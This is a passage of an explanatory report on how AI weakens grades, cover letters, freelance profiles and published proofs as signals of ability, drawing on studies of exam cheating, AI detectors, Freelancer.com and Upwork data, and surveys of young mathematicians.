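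Simulators also don't solve the firm's cost problem, because the firm can't bill clients for time trainees spend questioning an imaginary witness. In the example above, where the firm loses 10 on each trainee, a simulator would make hiring worthwhile only if it saved more than 10 in seniors' time, after subtracting its own cost, or got trainees to valuable work sooner. KPMG hopes simulators will help trainees learn faster.

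Rayo also suggests that trainees could accept lower pay for some years after their training, governments could offer grants or loans, or universities could teach enough general principles that graduates are worth more than AI from their first day. A grant of 15 per trainee would restore the firm's original gain of 5, but it would be hard to exclude firms that would have hired trainees anyway.

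## Judging university students when AI can do their coursework

A lawyer or surgeon who trains a beginner can watch that person work, but a university lecturer often sees only the finished essay or problem set and has to infer the student's ability from it. The grade is a signal, meaning something observable that outsiders use to judge an ability they can't easily see. Employers and graduate schools rely on this signal, and students use it to decide what they are good at.

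Coursework was never a perfect signal of ability, because students could copy from a friend or pay someone to write an essay. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) cites a review of surveys in which 30 percent of students admitted cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 55 percent during it. Unsupervised scores still reflected ability to some extent. At one American university, in 18 courses whose exams moved online during the pandemic, students' unsupervised scores had a correlation of 0.59 with their supervised ones, where 0 would mean no relation.

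A good essay can now come from a student who knows the subject, one who pasted the question into a chatbot, or one who had a chatbot improve a weak draft. The grade may therefore reflect work done with AI's help, though people who see it assume it shows what the student can do alone.

### AI answers in real marking

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes a test at the University of Reading in England in the summer of 2023. The researchers set up accounts for 33 fake students and submitted 63 answers to online exams in five psychology modules. GPT-4 wrote every answer, and the researchers did not edit the content. Real students took the same exams at home, and the university's rules did not allow AI. The markers did not know about the test.

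Markers flagged only four of the 63 AI answers, and only two of those flags mentioned AI. The AI answers scored about five percentage points, or half a degree class, higher than the students' answers. They scored lower only in the one final-year module, where the researchers had submitted just three essays.

Real students would probably be harder to catch, because they can edit what the AI writes. But markers in 2023 had only general guidance on misconduct, and lecturers today may be more suspicious. Later tests still give little reason to trust markers to spot AI work. In *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025), all but one of the graders said they could not tell GPT's answers from students' answers, even after learning which were which. *Evaluation in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of graduate coursework written by ChatGPT, in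 which specialists reading work in their own field were barely better than chance at detecting it.

It is much less clear how many students hand in such work. In autumn 2025 the student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 659 undergraduates there. The committee on AI in teaching at MIT (2026) reports that 46 percent of them used language models daily and another 30 percent several times a week. More than 80 percent used the models to explain course material, and more than half to complete coursework. The respondents were volunteers, and students at a technical university may use AI more than others do.

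Using AI is not always cheating, and students may not know when it is. In *AIDetection* (2025), a lecturer describes a course that allowed AI as long as students acknowledged it. Most students still struggled to apply the rule. Some thought of Grammarly's AI as a plain text editor, or did not count Google's AI summaries as AI.

### What grades still show

An economics course at Brown University shows how little a grade can reveal about a student's skill when AI can do the work. In March 2026 Roberto Serrano gave the class a take-home midterm. Students had eleven hours to complete a two-hour test and were not allowed to consult books. The average was 96 out of 100, whereas Serrano's earlier midterms, which were easier, had averaged between 65 and 80. Many students proved one result in the same convoluted way, and ChatGPT used the same method when Serrano gave it the questions. Serrano then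 announced a supervised final. Of the 86 students, 27 dropped the course or skipped the final. The other 59 averaged 48.8 on the final, down from 95.7 on the midterm.

Nerves, less time or a harder exam could all lower the average score. But even then, the students who did best on the midterm should have tended to do best on the final. Topaz and Bahl estimate that the correlation between the two scores would have been 0.4 to 0.7 under these explanations, but it was 0.06. They also simulated classes in which these causes lowered the scores, and the results almost never looked like those of Serrano's class.

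Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI. The scores can't confirm that, because a final on very different material would also have weakened the relationship between students' scores on the two exams. They also can't show that any particular student cheated.

Homework has also become a poorer guide to exam performance in some courses. In *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics in the Age* (2025), the correlation between homework and midterm scores was about 0.5 in business calculus but only 0.19 to 0.29 in a more advanced calculus course. It was slightly negative in one linear algebra class, though a result that small in a single class could be chance.

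*Argus* (2026) describes a program that scores programming homework for signs of AI use. In spring 2020, before ChatGPT existed, students with higher scores did slightly better in exams. By the spring 2026 midterms they did clearly worse, with a correlation of about −0.52 between homework score and exam mark. This doesn't show that AI lowered their marks, because weaker students may use AI more often. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* reports that the time students spent on word problems that AI could solve fell by about 12 percent relative to graph problems that were harder for AI, but only in unsupervised tests.

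Course grades may be more reliable than the grade on a single take-home task because they usually count exams too. The evidence is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) followed 319 courses at a university in Texas from 2018 to 2025. After ChatGPT came out, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in courses with a lot of writing and coding than in other courses. The rise was larger where homework counted for more. If students had learned more, courses that relied on exams should have shown a similar rise, so Chirikov thinks AI was doing some of the students' work.

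Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, found no reliable rise in grades among 138,386 students elsewhere in the United States. They can rule out an average effect above 0.11 points on the four-point grade scale, which is only slightly below Chirikov's estimate of a 0.12-point rise. Students' pre-university test scores also predicted their grades about as well as they had before ChatGPT. One reason may be that lecturers had been giving take-home work less weight in grades, a shift that began as courses recovered from the pandemic.

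### AI detectors and false accusations

Lecturers could keep setting essays as before if software could reliably recognise AI text, but the first detectors were poor. Scarfe and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew its detector, which had identified only 26 percent of AI-written text. Topaz and Bahl describe a 2023 test of fourteen detectors, which were right less than 80 percent of the time and missed about half of the AI text that a person had edited or a machine had paraphrased.

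Another 2023 study ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61 percent of these essays as AI-written, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth graders.

Those results describe the tools of 2023, and some detectors have since improved. In a 2026 comparison of four detectors on 160 documents, false alarms were rare, and one tool did well even on AI text disguised to look human. But only about 40 of the documents were entirely human-written, too few to measure the false alarm rate precisely. Popular tools can also disagree widely. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026), estimates from Grammarly's detector and ZeroGPT for the same student texts differed by 26 percentage points on average and by 80 in the worst case.

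Even a good detector's accusations will often be false if few students cheat. Suppose 1,000 students hand in essays and AI wrote 50 of them. A detector that catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest would flag 40 cheats and 19 honest students, so about a third of its accusations would be false.

Being accused is harmful in itself. In a study that Topaz and Bahl cite, students who went through proceedings for buying essays described "mess, stress and trauma". MIT's discipline committee does not accept an AI detector's output as sufficient evidence on its own.

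### What a rubric rewards

Marks can mislead even when students have permission to use AI. In November 2025, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan (*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, 2026). Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

Researchers randomly assigned the 13 classes to get ChatGPT (GPT-4o), a short training in causal reasoning, both or neither. The training was a 12-question game with instruction and feedback that taught students to explain why a cause has its effect and to state when a claim would not hold. Classes without the training played the same game without instruction or feedback. Everyone then wrote up to 180 words of advice on how to make alumni more aware of the university's branded merchandise and get them to buy and use it.

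Three trained master's students, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the answers from 1 to 5 using a written marking guide. Students who had neither ChatGPT nor the training averaged 2.09, and ChatGPT raised the score by 0.86 points. With 13 classes, random assignment may not have made the groups perfectly comparable, but the gap is large. Someone who saw only the marks would have thought the students with ChatGPT were far better at marketing.

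The training raised the variety of ideas within an answer by about half a standard deviation and made answers less like those of other students. Trained students more often explained why a proposal would work and where it would fail, but their scores were no higher, and perhaps slightly lower.

The rubric largely explains why. To earn a 5 for awareness, an answer had to combine many ways of reaching alumni, such as reunions and LinkedIn groups, with concrete tactics, such as limited editions and an ambassador scheme. The rubric gave no marks for explaining why a tactic would work or for whom it wouldn't. Answers that included such explanations scored lower than comparable answers, as did answers unlike those of other students. Students also had only 180 words, so a sentence about a proposal's limits left less room for another tactic.

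The rubric therefore rewarded a full list of conventional ideas, which GPT-4o could easily supply. But unusual ideas aren't necessarily good, and nobody tested whether the students' proposals sold more merchandise. A rubric that rewarded originality would also be harder to apply. The raters agreed much more on the scores for answers written with ChatGPT than on those for answers from the group with neither ChatGPT nor training (a correlation of 0.53 against 0.28).

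Students who had both the training and ChatGPT kept the extra variety, so having the tool did not stop them from using what they had learned. However, nobody tested the ChatGPT users without it afterwards, so the trial can't show whether they learned any marketing.

### Ways of changing assessment

An MIT committee concluded in August 2026 that AI can produce credible answers to almost any written assignment in the university's undergraduate courses. The committee expects alternatives to these assignments to need more teaching assistants and class time, but it does not say how many more hours they would take.

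This rough comparison of staff time assumes a course of 200 students and 20 minutes to mark each essay or exam script. It also assumes that an exam lasts three hours with one supervisor for every 40 students, that an oral exam takes 20 minutes with two examiners, and that reading the record of how a student wrote an essay takes ten minutes. The entries on who may be at a disadvantage are inferences from how each format works, not measured effects.

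| Response | Staff hours | Who may be at a disadvantage | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home essay, as before | 67 | Students who can't afford the best AI | Working without AI |
| Supervised, handwritten exam | 82 | Anxious students, and those with dyslexia or a hand injury | Research, revision and long projects |
| Oral exam | 133 | Anxious students, and those with a stammer or hearing loss | Sustained writing |
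| Two tracks, half the students in each | 76, plus a second set of tasks | Disabled students who rely on AI, if theirs is the track without it | In each track, the skill that the other one tests |
| Essay plus a record of how it was written | 100 | Students who draft on paper or feel watched | Whether the student could do it alone |
| Ban on AI in take-home work | 67, plus inquiries | Non-native writers and others whom detectors wrongly flag | Using AI well |

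**Supervised exams** are the most common answer so far. At Princeton, scheduled take-home finals fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 in spring 2026, according to figures that Topaz and Bahl cite. Supervision makes cheating much harder, though some Middlebury students still broke the rules on a test with supervisors present.

Scarfe and colleagues point out that exams at home suit students with mental health conditions or duties that make it hard to come to campus. Universities made other arrangements for such students before exams moved online and could do so again, but they would need more rooms and supervisors. The effect of anxiety on marks is hard to measure. In two online courses, scores were about 14 and 19 percentage points lower when a webcam recorded the students, but either stress or less cheating could explain the difference.

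The MIT committee mainly objects that time-limited exams don't give students time to think at length. If exams carry most of the marks, students also have less reason to work through the hard problem sets that build their skill. The committee doesn't want an MIT degree to show only that someone is good at "acing exams on paper".

The committee recommends **oral exams**, along with portfolios and take-home work that students then discuss in class. An examiner can ask why a student chose a particular step, which is hard to answer if someone else did the work. A ten-minute conversation about each essay would bring the total to 100 hours with one examiner, less than a full oral exam, and would keep the long written assignment. But different students get different questions, so their marks are harder to compare, and nervous students may know more than they manage to say. The committee also asks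 whether MIT should limit class sizes.

The committee suggests that departments could offer "AI Light" and "AI Heavy" versions of a class. The light version would suit students who object to how companies trained their AI models. Students in the heavy version could attempt much larger projects, such as building software close to commercial quality in one term. But the most expensive AI subscriptions cost $200 a month, and MIT gives each person up to $30 a month in credit, so a grade in the heavy version could partly reflect what a student can pay.

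**Marking the process.** Some writing and coding platforms save every version of a document, so a student who finishes hours of work in five minutes would stand out. The committee notes that students often find the record useful too. But a patient student could copy out a chatbot's essay over an evening, pausing and correcting along the way, so the record is better for catching careless cheating than for showing whether a student understands the work.

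**Bans.** The committee includes a complete ban among its sample policies but warns that nobody can really police AI use outside class, so a ban risks both undetected cheating and false accusations. It prefers rules justified by what the course teaches. MIT's *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (2026), a letter sent to staff that August, passed on the recommendation that every class post a clear policy with its reasons.

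### Should a degree certify work with AI or without it?

Some people argue that degrees should certify unassisted work because grades otherwise don't show what a graduate knows. Chirikov warns that less informative grades would make employers worse at matching people to jobs, and that students with inflated grades may overestimate themselves and neglect the basics. Graduates, like programmers who review AI's code, may also need unassisted skill to catch its mistakes.

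Others argue that graduates will use AI at work, so a test without it measures a skill few employers will ask for. The MIT committee itself asks whether most students still need to write complex programs by hand. In the student newspaper's survey, 70 percent agreed that skill with AI would matter in their careers, but only 25 percent thought MIT was preparing them to use it professionally.

*Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) proposes a way to grade coursework that AI can do. The instructor declares how well AI alone does on an assignment, which sets a baseline grade. It doesn't matter who typed the code, but students earn extra credit only if their program does something measurably better than the baseline. This method suits a program whose speed anyone can measure, but not a history essay. As AI improves, fewer students would beat the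 baseline, and those who did might only have used a better tool than the instructor did.

The dispute depends partly on whether people who work well alone also work best with AI. If they do, a single exam without AI could measure both abilities. But in the evidence so far, from the game experiment and the BCG trial described earlier, good results with AI were a poor guide to what people could do alone.

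One of the MIT committee's sample policies lets students use any AI on assignments if the main assessment takes place in class without it. Yao sees support for this in programming contests that ban AI. Under this policy, coursework with AI counts mainly as practice, and the grade still certifies what students can do without AI. A degree that also certified skill with AI would need a second mark, which would be fair only if universities gave every student equally good tools.

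## Judging job applicants when AI can write the application

Employers who can no longer learn much from graduates' marks still have the application letter. A letter is weak evidence of skill, but economists have a theory that explains why letters used to reveal anything about applicants and what AI changes.

### Why a letter can reveal ability

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence argued that a degree can help employers find able workers even if studying teaches nothing useful, as long as studying takes able people less effort than it takes others. A degree is then worth the effort only for able people, so employers can infer ability from it.

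The same reasoning applies to letters. Suppose applicants will spend up to three hours to get an interview. A strong applicant can write a good letter in one hour, but a weak one needs five because they must first find out what the job involves. Only strong applicants will write one, so an employer who interviews everyone with a good letter meets only strong applicants.

Now suppose AI lets any applicant, strong or weak, produce the letter in six minutes. If 20 of 100 applicants are strong, the employer gets 100 good letters instead of 20. With time for only 20 interviews, the employer might pick at random and would then meet about four strong applicants. Each applicant would have a one in five chance of an interview, which is worth 36 minutes of work to them. The letter takes only six, so everyone keeps writing.

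Application letters may all be better than before, but they no longer help employers tell strong applicants from weak ones, because writing one now takes both groups the same effort. A letter that took everybody two hours would be just as useless, since strong and weak applicants would have the same reason to write it or not.

Strong applicants can respond to easier imitation by submitting more work. Suppose that with AI, weak applicants need 12 minutes to reach the old standard and strong ones need six. A strong applicant could add a project plan and a work sample, enough that a weak applicant would need three hours to match the application. That is 15 times as much output as the old standard required, and it would take the strong applicant an hour and a half, compared with an hour before AI. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) derives this effect in a mathematical model.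 Easier imitation raises the standard that strong applicants must reach, and the extra work can outweigh the time AI saves, even when employers still correctly distinguish strong applicants from weak ones.

### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied whether this happened on Freelancer.com, where clients post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model graded how closely proposals addressed the specific job. Proposals that a freelancer had copied almost word for word from another application got no credit for tailoring.

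Before ChatGPT, freelancers spent an average of only a minute and a half reading a job post and writing the proposal. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised the chance of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $149. Freelancers with more tailored proposals also finished the job with a five-star rating more often, and the time they had spent applying explained much of this link.

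By spring 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring was worth only about $15, and tailoring no longer predicted a five-star result. Proposals varied more in tailoring than before, so a standard deviation was a bigger difference, and the same improvement was worth little more than a third of its old value. Tailoring also became a less reliable sign of effort. Among freelancers who used the site's own AI writing tool, those who spent longer on a proposal tended to send less tailored ones. The average job drew 63 applications instead of 29, so clients had more to read.

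All of this evidence comes from records of what people did, but other things changed in those years too. For example, clients may have started using AI to do simple coding jobs themselves and posted different jobs.

Galdin and Silbert built a model of the freelance market before ChatGPT and inferred each freelancer's ability from their price and the effort they put into applying. They then simulated the market without any signal from written applications, so that clients could judge freelancers only by price and by facts such as reputation and country. In the simulation, clients hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Wages fell by 5 percent. Clients were no worse off on average, because they paid less for the weaker work.

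Able freelancers lose so much in the simulation partly because they tend to have higher costs, so they struggle to win jobs on price alone. Facts such as reputation and country don't help them much either, because they explain only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. But the simulation is an extreme case. In the real market, tailoring an application kept some of its value to clients, and clients could look for other evidence.

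*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) provides a partial check, using data from the same site in the months around April 2023, when it gave some paying members the AI writing tool. The link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from clients to applicants) weakened by 52 percent, and the drop appeared within a month. It was larger among clients who had recently hired for similar work. Clients relied more on freelancers' track records, and the link between reputation scores and callbacks strengthened by 22 percent.

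Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion. This is some evidence against the simulated fall in wages, although five months may be too short for the market to adjust. It is weaker evidence about who got the jobs, because the same number of hires could include more weak freelancers. Letters may still contain some information about applicants. Freelancers who spent longer editing the AI's draft got more offers, and the same freelancer did better on the applications they edited for longer.

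### Whether evaluators can still recognise an expert

Nobody tested the freelancers' ability directly. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) avoided this problem by recruiting 343 people whose work experience they knew. In 2023 each person wrote one pitch in a field they had worked in and one in a field they had not, then revised both with ChatGPT. The fields included data science and management consulting. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing each read eight pitches and estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. The evaluators knew which pitches had been revised with ChatGPT.

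Evaluators rated the ChatGPT pitches slightly higher, but on average they gave writers a 45 percent chance of being an expert with or without ChatGPT. They found it harder to tell experts from others when writers used ChatGPT, and Cowgill and colleagues put the increase in screening errors at 4 to 9 percent. The 4 percent is the increase in evaluators' uncertainty, and the 9 percent is the increase in their errors on a logarithmic scale. On a plain scale, the average error rose so little that the increase could be chance.

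The evaluators were not good at identifying experts to begin with, so AI made their judgments only a little less informative. Across the whole experiment, they gave a writer more than an 80 percent chance of being an expert in 734 judgments, but the writer was an expert in only 394 of them, or 54 percent. Guessing would have been right half the time.

ChatGPT made evaluators more accurate when they judged writers from non-English-speaking countries. Cowgill and colleagues use a model to show that the effect depends on who gains more from the tool. People who lack expertise look like experts if it mostly helps them, but the gap between the two groups widens if it mostly helps experts. For example, an experienced teacher with poor English may know exactly what an education business needs, and ChatGPT can supply the wording.

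Employers may also read letters more selectively than these averages suggest. *Labor market signals* (2026), a paper on two field experiments with cover letters, found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters most but didn't get those applicants more interviews. The improvement was mostly in the standard passages, which influence recruiters less. The paper also reports that recruiters who learned about AI use put more value on good letters that people had written themselves, though recruiters can act on that preference only if they can tell which letters those are.

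### From credentials to price on Upwork

AI can write a freelancer's proposal but can't provide a degree or five years of good ratings, so clients who distrust only the writing should still value the rest of the profile. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, tested this at the UCLA Anderson School of Management with records from Upwork, another freelance site. The data cover 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

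1. They divided each freelancer's profile into four parts: how the person describes themselves, their education and employment, their ratings and feedback, and their hourly rate.
2. For each quarter, they fitted a model that predicts from these parts how many contracts each freelancer will get.
3. They calculated how much each part contributed to the prediction.
4. They compared how these contributions changed after ChatGPT in occupations where AI can do much of the work, such as translation, and in occupations where it can do little.

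In the most exposed occupations, the combined weight of the three parts that reflect skill fell by 7.8 percent relative to unexposed ones, while the weight of price rose by 1.1 percent. In the last year of data, the fall was 10.1 percent and the rise was 1.8 percent.

The 7.8 percent is not very informative by itself. The four contributions add up to the number of contracts the model predicts, and contracts in the most exposed occupations fell by about 7 percent, so some of the contributions had to shrink by roughly that much. It is more informative that the fall was spread almost evenly over self-description, credentials and ratings, and that price moved the other way.

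A second comparison depends less on that arithmetic. Freelancers with strong profiles get more contracts than those with weak ones, and this gap narrowed by 6.2 percent more in the most exposed occupations. Work also moved towards cheaper freelancers. Over the whole period, that shift could be due to chance, but it was clear in the last year, at 7.9 percent. If clients had begun to treat a high price as a sign of quality, work would have moved towards expensive freelancers instead.

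Siddiq and Zhang saw each freelancer's profile only as it stood in March 2026. Someone who cut their rate in 2025 therefore appears to have charged the lower rate all along, and people who had closed their accounts are missing. The ratings are more reliable because Siddiq and Zhang reconstructed them for each quarter.

### Does skill matter less, or is it harder to see?

Siddiq and Zhang favour the first explanation, which they call the commoditization of labour. If an expert and a novice translator use the same AI and deliver similar texts, a client has no reason to pay for the expert's record. This fits the findings that AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak customer-service agents and between junior and senior patent lawyers while they used it. It also explains why clients discounted degrees and ratings, even though a chatbot can't produce them.

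But ratings can become less informative too. A five-star rating from 2021 doesn't show how well someone works with AI, and one from 2025 may reflect the tool as much as the person. A client who cares a great deal about skill could still reasonably give both ratings less weight.

The coding jobs on Freelancer.com support this second explanation. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers who had spent longer on their application still finished more jobs with five stars, and the link was almost as strong as before. Some trait of the freelancer, perhaps diligence more than skill, still affected the work, but clients could no longer see it in the proposal.

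The findings on reputation also differ between the two sites. Clients on Freelancer.com relied on it more in 2023, while clients in exposed occupations on Upwork came to rely on it less. Clients may have turned to track records when letters lost their value, and later found that track records mattered less too. This sequence is a guess, because the studies also differ in their methods and types of work.

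Clients may also focus on price because they have more offers to compare. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study of 312,143 freelancers in which many newcomers joined a large platform after ChatGPT's release. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports that contracts fell by 2 percent and earnings by 5 percent in freelance occupations exposed to AI, with larger declines for experienced freelancers. Commoditization, poorer signals of skill and new competitors would each produce that pattern.

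To test whether clients are right, researchers could have independent judges grade finished work without knowing who did it. If strong freelancers still deliver better work, clients are overlooking something, but if the work is equally good, the clients are right. The answer may well differ between translation and coding.

### Tests and interviews

In the pitch experiment, evaluators offered an average of $39 for a background check or market research on a writer who had used ChatGPT, against $37 for one who had not. The difference is a modest sign that employers want evidence that is harder to fake. Psychologists were measuring how well such evidence predicts job performance long before chatbots. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, pooled decades of studies that compared applicants' results with their later performance.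 The last column of the table is an inference from how each method works.

| Method | Correlation with later job performance | How an applicant could use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.42 | Reading out suggested answers on a video call |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | Looking up answers if nobody supervises |
| Sample of the work itself | 0.33 | Having AI do the task at home |
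| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | As in a structured interview |

These correlations come mainly from people who took the tests and did the jobs without AI, so they are a fair guide to supervised tests and in-person interviews, where applicants still work alone, but not to take-home tasks. Columbia Business School (2025) suggests live assessments and task-based exercises in its summary of the pitch experiment, and adds that researchers still need to study AI's effect on interviews. Yao's results from programming contests that ban AI also support using supervision.

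Testing every applicant is expensive. An average coding job on Freelancer.com attracts 63 applicants and pays about $108, and spending half an hour with each applicant would take more than 31 hours. Larger employers can afford more testing, but they still have to choose whom to test, and cover letters used to help them choose. Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial contracts, which let an employer learn about someone on the job. These suit freelancers better than people who would have to leave a permanent job.

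More checking by employers might backfire. In Vaccari's model, AI companies choose which applicants to build their tools for. When employers can check more, a company may profit more by switching from helping strong applicants to helping weak ones, and employers can end up knowing less about applicants. This is a theoretical possibility that no data support yet.

Employers can avoid the cost of testing applicants by relying on work history instead, but newcomers have none. This makes it even harder for young people to get hired in occupations where firms already hire fewer juniors.

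A **test that allows AI** measures assisted performance, which may be what the job requires. It needs careful marking, because an employer who counted finished answers in the data-science hiring test described earlier would have favoured the people more likely to produce invalid solutions. The consulting experiment at BCG suggests that such a test also doesn't show much about what an applicant can do alone. Little is known yet about how well these tests predict later performance.

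The evidence for **AI interviewers** is better. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to get a job offer than those interviewed by humans, and 17 percent more likely to still be in the job after a month. Transcripts show that the AI drew out more information relevant to the hiring decision. However, staying for a month is only a rough measure of doing the job well, and an AI interviewer doesn't stop applicants from using AI to answer.

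### Whether people will learn less

Before AI, strong applicants in the letter example gained two hours per application and weak ones gained nothing, so ability was worth two hours. With AI and interviews given at random, both gain half an hour, so ability no longer helps anyone get an interview. Someone deciding whether to spend a year learning a trade therefore has one less reason to do it, though a skilled worker may still do better in the interview, earn more and keep the job.

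Evidence supports the first step of this argument, since clients on both freelance sites now give less weight to some signs of skill. The second step, that people respond by learning less, is an inference. Siddiq and Zhang say that incentives to earn certificates and build a portfolio may weaken, but they didn't measure whether anyone stopped. Cowgill and colleagues' model predicts that applicants put less effort into a letter when it counts for less. Average time per application on Freelancer.com did fall, from about 88 seconds before ChatGPT to 65 in 2024, but that is time spent applying, not learning, and AI shortens it anyway.

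In one survey, however, most workers said they spend more time learning than they did before ChatGPT, according to *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market*, a summary from Washington University in St. Louis. The increase came mainly from people who see AI as a useful way to build skills, and it held across age groups. People may overstate how much they study, and some of that time probably goes into learning to use AI.

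A direct test would be to follow freelancers in exposed and unexposed occupations and count the courses and certificates they complete each year. The Upwork data don't allow this because they record each person's credentials only as of March 2026.

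## Judging researchers when AI can produce the results

Universities hire mathematicians largely for the theorems they have proved. A new theorem used to be much better evidence of ability than a cover letter, because few people could prove one without years of training. Proving theorems is also how mathematicians get that training. A doctoral student spends years on unsolved problems and writes up the results as a dissertation. If AI supplies the proofs, the student may miss that practice, and the university can no longer tell from the dissertation what the student can do.

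### What AI can now prove

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out that had been open for 167 years. *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, reports that the work took about six weeks. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The computer verified the proof before any mathematician understood why the argument works. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove the hypothesis together around 2050.

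Hiring committees rarely see anything on that scale, so smaller results matter more for judging researchers. Etingof and Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that a language model can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. In Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*, a mathematician describes being overtaken by someone who used an OpenAI model and a supercomputing cluster. The model had devised a more intricate version of a known algorithm, which would have taken the mathematician's team months to develop.

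As with cover letters, strong and weak researchers can now produce the same document with similar effort. Koberda (2026), in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, points out that this also affects mathematicians who never use AI, because a reader can't tell from a finished proof who or what did the thinking. Skill still matters for checking proofs, though. Koberda notes that almost anyone can get an AI to write a subtly wrong proof, but finding the mistake may take years of training.

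### What young mathematicians expect

Graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) have the most to lose, because they still need to convince someone to hire them. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, published in October 2026, presents a survey by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, researchers at MIT. They planned a small questionnaire in their own department so that they could write to the department about AI. According to DeepTech, the questionnaire spread to nearly 60 institutions and received 268 anonymous replies.

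*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports a survey in which about 70 percent of respondents said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and 9 percent said it had risen. Seventy-six percent expected a permanent post to be harder to get, and 7 percent expected it to be easier. When asked how they would feel if AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 people answered "very unhappy" and six answered "very happy".

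More than half of the respondents who used AI in their research disliked using it, yet more than 60 percent paid for a subscription themselves. About 17 percent of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this mainly to fear of falling behind people who publish faster.

The survey's answers about motivation are the most relevant to skill. Some 77 percent of respondents felt less motivated to do research, and 10 percent felt more motivated. For freelancers, the idea that people will learn less once ability no longer earns them more was only an inference. These answers support it somewhat more directly because they come from people who are still training. But the survey did not test anyone's mathematics, and discouraged students may still work through as many problems as before.

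The 70 percent figure counts everyone whose estimate fell, by any amount, so it doesn't show that seven in ten graduate students are thinking of quitting, as DeepTech reported in its headline. A drop from 90 percent to 85 counts the same as a drop from 90 to 10. Worried people are also probably overrepresented, because respondents chose to answer a questionnaire about the trouble AI was causing.

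Some of the pessimism may have other causes. *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026), from computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity*, describes American universities freezing or cutting hiring because of poor finances, along with problems over visas and research funding. The post covers theoretical computer science, but mathematics departments depend on the same university budgets.

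Almost everyone answered the survey before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, and before the Riemann proof. Respondents to a new survey might be more pessimistic. Romero acknowledges that they could also be more optimistic, if universities come to value work that used to count for little.

### The STOC 2027 rules

Theoretical computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the leading ones. In a document explaining STOC's new rules, the committee of 99 researchers that chooses its papers wrote that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them. The committee feared a surge in submissions, more mediocre papers, and speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own results.

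The STOC 2027 call for papers limits each person to five submissions. Authors must be human and give their names, and the papers are public. At least one author of each paper must record a private 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use.

The two previous meetings drew about 800 submissions each. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, and perhaps many more without the rules. STOC's public list has 1,665.

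The limit of five submissions per author was meant to keep the total low enough for the committee to discuss papers properly. It doesn't restrict how many people submit, so 333 people working alone could reach 1,665 submissions without breaking it. Fortnow adds in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the limit might hurt students whose supervisors are very active, presumably because a supervisor who already has five submissions can't be an author on the student's paper.

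The rules may still have slowed the growth. Submissions roughly doubled at STOC, compared with increases of 50 percent at SODA and 66 percent at ITCS, two other theory conferences. But STOC's deadline came later, in a year when AI tools were improving quickly. The total is also a poor measure of quality, because it includes papers by experts who now work faster as well as papers by people who don't understand what they submitted.

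Naming authors makes them answerable for their papers and helps the committee find reviewers without conflicts of interest. STOC had hidden authors' names since 2023. If the names return, reviewers who can no longer infer an author's ability from a proof may rely on the author's reputation to judge the proof. An unknown student with a good result would then do worse than a professor with an equally good one.

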